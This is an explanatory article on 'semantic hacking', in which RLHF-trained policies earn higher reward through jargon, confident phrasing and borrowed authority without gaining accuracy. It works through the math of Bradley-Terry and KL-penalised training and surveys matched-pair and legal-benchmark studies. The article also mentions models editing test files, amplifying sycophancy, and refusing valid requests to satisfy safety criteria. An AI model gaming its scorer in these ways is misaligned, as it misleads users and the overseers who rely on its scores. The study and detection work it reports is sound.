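# Semantic hacking: how jargon-heavy answers earn reward without being accurate, and how fact-checking detects it

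## What semantic hacking is and how reward training makes it possible

Semantic hacking occurs when a language model trained to write high-scoring answers raises its score by sounding expert, through technical vocabulary and a professional tone, while the factual accuracy of its answers stays the same or falls. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It is hard to notice because jargon-heavy answers look better, and a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

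### How a score trains a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of a model at this stage and one with further training. Llama 3.1 405B, at the first stage, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then runs on into internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models name the right president, but the further training changed how the answer is written. Lambert describes the part of that training based on human preferences as largely a matter of style.

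Reward training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers first teach a language model to respond to questions. Next they collect many comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question, such as "Does regular exercise lower blood pressure?", and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the last step, the original model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This score is called the training reward. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during this step. Optimisation pressure is how far the process pushes the policy towards higher reward.

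The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's text, derives the formula behind most reward models from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is its share of the two strengths together:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces it with a score $r_i$ that can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

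$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The probability that the judge picks an answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being picked with a gap of one point, and an 88% chance with a gap of two. Training fits the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over all the comparisons, where $r_c$ is the score of the answer the person chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one they rejected. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

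No term in this formula represents accuracy. The data contain each rater's choice but not the reason for it. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally accurate answers, one plain and one technical, and pick the technical one 60% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the pairs, the loss is lowest when the technical answer scores $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ points higher. The raters may have found the technical answers more precise, or they may have been unable to check them and taken the vocabulary as a sign of expertise. In both cases, the reward model adds 0.41 points for technical wording.

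### AI judges, rubrics and the penalty for drifting

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often prompt a general language model to score or compare answers as an AI judge. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not solve the problem. The policy now trains against one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

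Many developers also give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In the notation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score the judge gives on it. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, since a developer can see which criterion an answer passed. But each criterion is a sentence in ordinary language, and the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets it. The method has spread beyond research prototypes: Shan and Shao point to technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that production systems increasingly build rubric-like criteria into training.

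A program can score work in mathematics and code by checking the final answer or running tests. No such program exists for an open question about exercise and blood pressure, so training relies on reward models, judges and rubrics instead.

Whatever the source of the score, training usually includes a brake. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

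Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. In practice, the training program samples an answer from the policy, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and multiplies it by $\beta$ to get the penalty. If the policy is now ten times as likely to write an answer as the starting model was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points. The 0.41 points for technical wording in the example above would still exceed that penalty.

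The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy from producing gibberish that happens to score well. It does little against jargon, because it measures distance from the starting model and not accuracy. A starting model trained on many medical papers already assigns technical prose a fairly high probability, so moving towards it adds little to the penalty.

### From reward hacking to semantic hacking

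Almost every score in machine learning stands in for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stand in for working code. Reward hacking means pursuing a strategy that scores highly but is not the behaviour the designers wanted. The report describes a recent case that involved only vocabulary. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers that did not. The policies learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, which also overused them. The same mechanism would be much harder to spot with technical terms, because readers can mistake those for a sign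 of medical competence.

The RLHF Book distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In reward hacking the metric itself is wrong from the start, so the policy scores well even on new questions, as long as the same reward model scores them. One of the book's examples, verbose and confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, is close to semantic hacking. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues also lists authoritative tone among the shortcuts that won human approval during training and that a policy can then exploit.

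Writers disagree about how bad the outcome must be before it counts. The survey credits Skalse and co-authors with a strict definition, on which optimising the stand-in has to make true performance worse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who trained models against judges with a known bias, use a looser one. They write the judge's score as a sum:

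$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

with $r_{\text{true}}$ the real quality of the answer, $B$ the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random noise. Hacking occurs when the expected value of $B$ rises during training while the expected value of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

From here on, "semantic hacking" refers to a narrow case of the looser definition, in which the bias is toward wording that signals expertise and the part of quality at issue is factual accuracy. Accuracy does not have to fall for training to count as semantic hacking. For example, a thousand training steps might raise the reward and fill the answers with terminology while accuracy stays the same.

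### An uncommon and unsettled term

Few researchers use the phrase "semantic hacking", and those who do mean different things by it. Wang, Hao and colleagues use it for every exploit available to a policy when a language model is the judge, including flattery, self-praise and length. Oddly, a judge's preference for technical words would fall under "lexical" bias in their classification, which they treat as semantically irrelevant, while they treat self-praise as semantically relevant.

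Shan and Shao instead use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy the literal wording of a rubric but violate its intended meaning. They name three types. A policy may pad its answers for the sake of completeness, satisfy one criterion at the expense of another (such as refusing valid requests in the name of safety), or repeat the rubric's keywords without doing the work they refer to. The third type most closely resembles the use of jargon. Shan and Shao present the concept as their own synthesis of the literature and distinguish it from findings they regard as established, such as the general tendency of a policy to over-optimise a proxy.

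"Semantic" has another meaning in programming. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) distinguishes "syntactic" hacks, such as editing the test files, from "semantic" ones, where code technically meets a specification but misses its purpose.

The oldest use of the term "semantic hacking" refers to attacks on the meaning of information, as opposed to attacks on code or hardware. *The history of the semantic hacking project* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) describes a Dartmouth College project that studied such attacks from 2001 to 2003. Its main example is a 1999 stock fraud in which three people posted more than 500 deceptive messages about a defunct company and drove its shares from cents to $15 within a day. That deception was deliberate, but semantic hacking can arise in language model training without anyone intending it, because training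 reinforces the answers that score well.

### One question, four answers

Three quite different things can happen when an answer fills up with jargon, and they call for different remedies. An invented example separates them. The question is "Does regular exercise lower blood pressure?", and a plain, correct answer might run:

> Yes. Regular exercise usually lowers blood pressure a little, and more in people whose blood pressure is high. This is partly because blood vessels widen, so blood flows through them more easily.

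The first case is jargon that is accurate but needless. This technical answer makes the same claims:

> Yes. Habitual exercise typically produces a modest reduction in systolic and diastolic pressure, with a larger effect in hypertensive individuals. Part of the mechanism is vasodilation, which reduces systemic vascular resistance.

The rewrite is harder to read for someone who asked in everyday words, and it tells them nothing new. If it scores higher, the extra reward doesn't reflect any gain in accuracy.

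In the second case the jargon carries a false claim. The false answer differs from the technical one only in its last sentence:

> Yes. Habitual exercise typically produces a modest reduction in systolic and diastolic pressure, with a larger effect in hypertensive individuals. The mechanism is a rise in angiotensin II, which reduces systemic vascular resistance.

Angiotensin II is a hormone that narrows blood vessels and raises blood pressure. Doctors prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of drugs, to reduce the body's production of it. The explanation is therefore backwards, but the opening "Yes" is still correct, so a scorer who checks only the verdict will miss the error.

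The third case is jargon that makes no checkable claim at all:

> The relationship between habitual physical activity and haemodynamic regulation merits an integrative cardiometabolic perspective. Within such a multifactorial framework, neurohumoral and vascular considerations warrant nuanced, individualised appraisal.

This empty answer doesn't include a yes or no. It also contains no errors, so it is hard to detect with any method that looks for them.

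Counting claims lets us measure the difference between the answers. An atomic claim is a short statement from an answer that a checker can verify separately, and factual precision is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. The plain answer contains five claims: exercise lowers blood pressure, the fall is small, it is larger in people with high blood pressure, vessels widen, and the widening eases the flow. The evidence supports all five, so the answer's precision is 100%, as is the technical answer's. The false answer keeps the first three claims and replaces the other two with claims that the evidence doesn't support, so its precision is 60%. The empty answer contains no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but a badly written program might report it as 100%.

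Suppose an AI judge scores the four answers with an invented rubric that gives five points for stating that exercise lowers blood pressure, three for explaining how, and two for a professional tone. A judge that does not look up angiotensin II gives the plain answer 8, the technical answer 10, the false answer 10 and the empty answer 2, so the false answer beats the plain correct one. Training on these scores would push the policy away from plain wording and would not favor the true mechanism over the false one. A laxer judge that accepted "neurohumoral and vascular considerations" as an explanation would give the empty answer 5.

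These failures also occur in legal writing. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models, lists "legalese padding" in its taxonomy of hacks, meaning Latin maxims without substance. This is an example of an empty answer. The taxonomy also has separate entries for invented cases or statutes and for fluent answers that are factually wrong, which are both examples of false answers.

### Why jargon alone proves nothing

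Technical terms can make an answer more precise. Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow, and a cardiologist can tell from "systemic vascular resistance" which of the two has changed. "Systolic and diastolic" specifies that both numbers on the monitor fall. Some readers don't need this detail, but a physician who asked the question would be right to prefer the technical answer, and a reward model trained on physicians' choices should score it higher.

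Counting technical words doesn't separate true answers from false ones either. The technical answer and the false answer share nearly all their vocabulary, and the only term that distinguishes them, angiotensin II, would also fit in a correct answer about how those drugs work. A false answer on its own is also weak evidence of semantic hacking, since models make some mistakes that no reward encouraged.

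To show semantic hacking, a researcher has to connect jargon, reward and accuracy. One way is to track all three across training checkpoints. Another is to compare a matched pair, two answers to one question that differ in a single feature, like the plain and technical answers above. Any gap between those two answers' scores comes from the wording. The researcher has to measure accuracy separately from the training reward, because they doubt that the reward tracks accuracy. They can use a reference score, a more trusted judgement of quality that developers keep out of training, or manual review, in which people check a sample of the answers against sources.

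## Theory: how optimisation enlarges a small preference for jargon

When a scorer gives slightly higher rewards for technical wording, optimisation can turn a policy that seldom uses jargon into one that uses it in most answers. Accuracy may also fall, depending mainly on whether the jargon-heavy answers are wrong more often than the plain ones and how well the scorer detects errors.

### Bias and noise do different things

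Wang, Hao and colleagues model reward as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The simplest bias towards jargon adds a fixed bonus to every jargon-heavy answer and nothing to the rest.

Noise alone can't produce hacking in the simplest case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when true quality $q$ and an independent noise term $\epsilon$ both follow bell curves. With both averages set to zero, an answer that scores $s$ has an expected quality of

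$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the scoring error is of another kind, such as a bonus that tends to go to wrong answers.

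### What penalised training aims at

The best possible policy under the KL-penalised training objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's outputs, gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula.

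*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters. A bonus equal to $\beta$ multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7, and a bonus of three times $\beta$ multiplies them by about 20.

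If raters choose the technical answer 60% of the time, their odds of choosing it are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the technical answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

The formula describes an ideal end point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms, only approximate this objective. A real run may stop well short of that end point.

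### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a starting model's answers are jargon-heavy. These are accurate 60% of the time and the plain ones 80% of the time, so overall accuracy is 76%. The score doesn't depend on accuracy, but it is 0.3 points higher for jargon-heavy answers. This bias is weak, since between two otherwise equal answers, such a scorer would pick the jargon-heavy one 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is $3\beta$.

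The starting odds of jargon are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by $e^3 \approx 20$ gives odds of about 5, which is a share of 83%. Accuracy becomes $0.83 \times 60\% + 0.17 \times 80\%$, or about 63%. The average reward meanwhile rises from 0.06 to 0.25 points. Lowering $\beta$ with the bonus held at 0.3 points raises the optimisation pressure:

| $\beta$ | Jargon-heavy answers | Average reward | Accuracy |
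|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.06 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 | 72% |
| 0.15 | 65% | 0.19 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.06 | 97% | 0.29 | 61% |

The jargon-heavy answers are still right 60% of the time and the plain ones 80%, because the formula multiplies accurate and inaccurate jargon by the same factor. Accuracy falls because the policy writes the less reliable kind of answer more often, not because it has lost any knowledge. The fall equals the gap in accuracy between the two kinds (20 points) times the rise in the share of jargon (0.63), or about 13 points. It can't exceed 16 points here, since the share of jargon can't pass 100%.

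Developers sometimes reset the starting model to the trained policy and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that doing this $k$ times is equivalent in theory to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the example, a second round would take jargon to 99%. In the paper's experiments, the training reward behaved as predicted, but true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower $\beta$.

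### When accuracy need not fall

The example relies on two assumptions: the score ignores accuracy, and jargon goes with error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result that shows what happens without them. For any measurable feature $g$ of an answer, such as being accurate, the change from the starting model to the optimum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

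(Their $\beta$ is $1/\beta$ here.) Accuracy falls only when the covariance is negative, which happens when the starting model's accurate answers tend to score lower than its inaccurate ones.

If jargon and accuracy are independent, the covariance is zero. If both kinds of answer are accurate 76% of the time, the share of jargon-heavy answers still rises to 83%, while accuracy stays at 76%. This still counts as semantic hacking. If jargon-heavy answers are accurate 80% of the time and plain answers 60%, overall accuracy rises from 64% to 77%, even though the score doesn't measure it.

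The outcome also changes if the scorer detects accuracy, even weakly. If the scorer in the original example also gives a bonus for accurate answers, a bonus of $0.6\beta$, a fifth of the size of the jargon bonus, is enough to hold accuracy at 76%. A bonus of one $\beta$ raises accuracy to 82%, though 81% of answers are still heavy in jargon. Without the jargon bonus, the same accuracy bonus would have raised accuracy to 90%, but a developer who saw it rise from 76% to 82% would have little reason to suspect that the jargon bonus had limited the gain.

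The effect also depends on the share of answers that are jargon-heavy before optimisation. If that share is one in 10,000, a twentyfold rise in the odds brings it to only 0.2%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect using sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting for high reward made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not measure jargon.

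### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection applies optimisation pressure without any training. The model writes $n$ answers to a question, the scorer rates them and the system returns the highest-rated one. A larger $n$ means more pressure.

In the worked example, where only jargon affects the score, the system returns a plain answer only if all $n$ candidates are plain. The chance of a jargon-heavy answer is therefore $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 59% for $n = 4$ and 83% for $n = 8$. The result for eight candidates is about the same as for the training run with $\beta = 0.1$. A bonus of 0.001 points would have the same effect as one of 0.3, because selection depends only on which answer ranks first. Noise in the score weakens this effect, since a plain answer can then outrank a jargon-heavy one by chance.

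Editing a prompt can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is only one case, but it is unusually direct because accuracy was measured separately from the judge's score.

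### Gao's curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" score, as the reference. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

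The training reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. At small $d$ the first term dominates, so quality improves. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Like stopping early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

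Because simple noise can't make quality fall, the falling half of the curve implies another kind of scoring error. The experiment couldn't show errors that the gold model shared with human raters, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Their example is labellers choosing answers that only appear to match what they want. A preference for jargon could easily be such an error. If the gold model shared it, the gold score would keep rising as the answers filled with terminology.

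### What later work revised

True reward can rise and then fall as optimisation increases, but other patterns are possible. Wahi calculated exact results for a toy problem with five possible answers. When the scorer overrated rare, poor answers, best-of-n selection first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. When the scorer overrated a worthless answer that was already common, true reward fell from the start. By analogy, a model that already writes a lot of unreliable jargon might not improve early in optimisation, so a developer would have no peak to stop at.

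In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when the KL penalty protects quality. If huge scoring errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can reach any average reward while staying close to the starting model and being no better than it. If such errors are very rare and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Huge errors seemed to be very rare in the open reward models they examined. A modest, fixed bonus for jargon isn't heavy-tailed either, but it breaks the independence condition if answers with more jargon tend to be less accurate. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

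Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further pressure brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root form fitted well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm did about equally well. Over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows only 1.4-fold, so extra data helps slowly. It may not help at all against a bias the raters share. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, and the reward model still learns the raters' preference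 for agreement.

Results with AI judges are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against AI judges and rated the results with a larger judge, using Elo ratings like those in chess. One policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, but others were still improving near the end of training. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 360 to about 1,120, so more optimisation pressure helped over that range. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight comparisons. The larger judge's ratings may be unreliable, because in one setting 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

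### What theory cannot settle

The formulas treat the size of the jargon bonus as a known input. Researchers can estimate it by scoring matched pairs, and the estimate will differ between scorers.

Whether jargon-heavy answers are less accurate than plain ones is harder to establish. The worked example used an invented accuracy gap of 20 points. With a gap of 2 points, the same increase in jargon would lower accuracy by little more than 1 point. Measuring the real gap requires fact-checking a starting model's answers and comparing the jargon-heavy ones with the plain ones. Even then, the gap could change during training. A policy might learn to add technical terms to answers it would have got right anyway, without changing accuracy, or it might learn to add impressive but false mechanisms. If the scorer penalises errors but not omissions, the policy might score best by avoiding the question.

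## Matched-pair tests of reward models and AI judges

To estimate how much extra reward a scorer gives for jargon, researchers use matched pairs of answers that should differ only in wording. Such pairs are hard to write because a technical rewrite often changes the length, the tone or even the claims.

### Rewriting each answer twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested jargon along with length, list formatting, agreement with the user and vagueness. The jargon test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots.

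OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered each question. It then rewrote the answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon", and finally rewrote that version in simple words for non-experts. The researchers compared only the two rewrites.

The test compares the jargon-heavy rewrite with a plain rewrite instead of the original answer because a model that rewrites a text also changes other things, such as smoothing the grammar or altering the length. A comparison with the original would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of jargon. With two rewrites, they should largely cancel out.

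They may not cancel completely. One sample answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The technical version adds a new claim about how exercise works, that it promotes "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. A scorer could be rewarding this extra content. The researchers told GPT-4o to "change *nothing* else" when it lengthened an answer, but they didn't include this restriction when they told it to add jargon.

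For each pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the jargon-heavy answer minus the score of the plain one, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters preferred the jargon-heavy answer and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The study used two measures:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0) \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\,\right|$$

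Skew is the share of pairs in which the scorer favours jargon. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is the rate at which people choose jargon, which need not be 50%.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. The participants were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through the survey site Prolific, and the study didn't require them to know the subject. The scorers were four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, Skywork.

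### Jargon scores against human choices

People preferred the jargon-heavy answer in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models gave it the higher score in 47.5%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

A skew of 47.5% means the reward models had almost no preference between jargon and plain wording, whereas people clearly favoured plain wording. Jargon could still earn a positive bonus on average, because skew measures how often jargon wins, not by how much. If jargon won by one point in 47.5% of pairs and lost by half a point in the rest, the average bonus would be about 0.2 points. Training responds to the size of the gaps, so testing the theory requires the average bonus, which can't be calculated from skew alone.

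The miscalibration result shows that the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people would prefer. A scorer that picked the jargon-heavy answer at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the human majority about 49% of the time. A rule that always picked the plain answer would disagree in only 20.9% of pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The researchers dropped ties and split votes, which left 91 jargon pairs. The agreement rate on these was 77.3%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies that only about a third of the pairs were unanimous, compared with the quarter expected if three people voted at random. The overall preference for plain wording is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any single pair.

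The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the answer that agreed more with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose the jargon answer 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(54.4/45.6) \approx 0.18$ points. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of that size would multiply a policy's odds of writing jargon by about six at the optimum.

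But these were not matched pairs, so the technical answers may have been more complete or accurate, in which case the raters were right to choose them. When the rewrites isolated jargon from those qualities, people mostly rejected it. The researchers suggest that isolating the jargon also made it easier to notice.

The study measured jargon and reward but did not check the facts in either rewrite. Its results show that these reward models value jargon more than lay readers do, but can't show whether the models favor it at the expense of accuracy.

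### False authority in legal answers

Tests with planted errors come closer to measuring accuracy, because experts know in advance which answer is worse. The *HARVE* paper introduced one such test, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance, and the other 419 come from LLMBar, an earlier test of how well models judge whether an answer follows instructions.

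Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the legal questions and the good answers, using model-written examples and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one type of fault, and three law students reviewed the pairs under attorney supervision. The hacked legal answers were 1% longer than the good ones on average, so length can't explain much of the difference in scores.

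The researchers scored the pairs with eight open reward models and reported how often the good answer scored higher. Random choice would give 50%. The table shows results for five of the 13 fault types and the average over all 13.

| Reward model | Invented sources | Legalese padding | Irrelevant real citations | Missing legal element | Removed caveats | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
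| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 34% | 87% | 46% | 59% | 71% | 68% |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 94% | 81% | 96% | 46% | 74% | 70% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 44% | 67% | 54% | 67% | 21% | 74% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 85% | 84% | 66% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 90% | 86% | 76% | 59% | 57% | 71% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 85% | 61% | 72% | 69% | 63% | 84% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 84% | 84% | 76% | 57% | 40% | 72% |
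| InternLM2 (20B) | 98% | 75% | 79% | 61% | 77% | 80% |

Each legal column is based on 62 to 70 test pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger differences don't follow model size, since the largest model scored below two smaller ones overall.

The reward models did worst on answers with caveats removed, scoring the good answer higher in only 60% of pairs on average. These hacked answers drop words like "likely" and "generally" and present the conclusion as certain. This changes the substance of a legal answer, because saying a tenant will win is false if the tenant will only probably win. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the overconfident version at least as high as the good answer in 79% of pairs. By contrast, the models scored answers that reversed the burden of proof below the good answer in 97% of pairs on average. On 47 LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer was fluent but factually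 wrong, the good answer scored higher 62–81% of the time.

Legalese padding is the closest match to needless jargon, because the hacked answer keeps the legal conclusion and only makes the wording heavier. All eight models favoured the plainer answer in most pairs, choosing it 78% of the time on average, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues found near-indifference. The choice of models may explain part of the gap, since the two reward models that appear in both studies, Skywork-Llama-3.1 and GRM-Llama-3.2, have the lowest scores for legalese here. Empty Latin maxims may also be cruder than a fluent technical rewrite, and so easier to penalise.

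The figures for invented sources may overstate how well reward models resist them. In one sample pair, a tenant with mold and unreliable heating asks about defences against eviction and the procedural steps to take. The good answer lists the steps, from keeping photographs to filing a response in court. The hacked answer cites a made-up Pennsylvania case and leaves out most of those steps to keep the length similar. A reward model could score it lower for the omission without detecting that the case is fake.

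### Confident and fashionable phrasing

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how reward models respond to hedging on questions with known answers. Some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and others were stated directly. All five reward models significantly favoured wrong answers stated directly over the same wrong answers with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The experiment did not test jargon, but it shows that a reward model can give more weight to confident wording than to a correct answer.

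Small changes in wording can raise a reward model's score. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of prose in research papers on language technology, compared sentences with and without a clause beginning "rather than". Four reward models scored the sentences higher with the clause than without it, and higher than control versions of the same length. In sentences from 2019, only two of the four clearly favoured the clause over the control. The comparison did not test whether the sentences were true.

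### AI judges and borrowed authority

AI judge tests from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the judges were much weaker than current models. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed authority bias among the biases of AI judges and tested for it by adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers, following a method by Chen and co-authors.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how much a false statement and bad style each lower an AI judge's scores. They altered one model's answers to a standard set of questions in several ways, then had GPT-4o mini judge each version against another model's answers. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

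The changes weren't equal in size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one fact, which the judge had to recognize as wrong. The researchers also had four judges rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Style ratings correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, and correctness ratings at 0.88. Because each judge rated every quality, its overall judgment of an answer may have influenced all its ratings.

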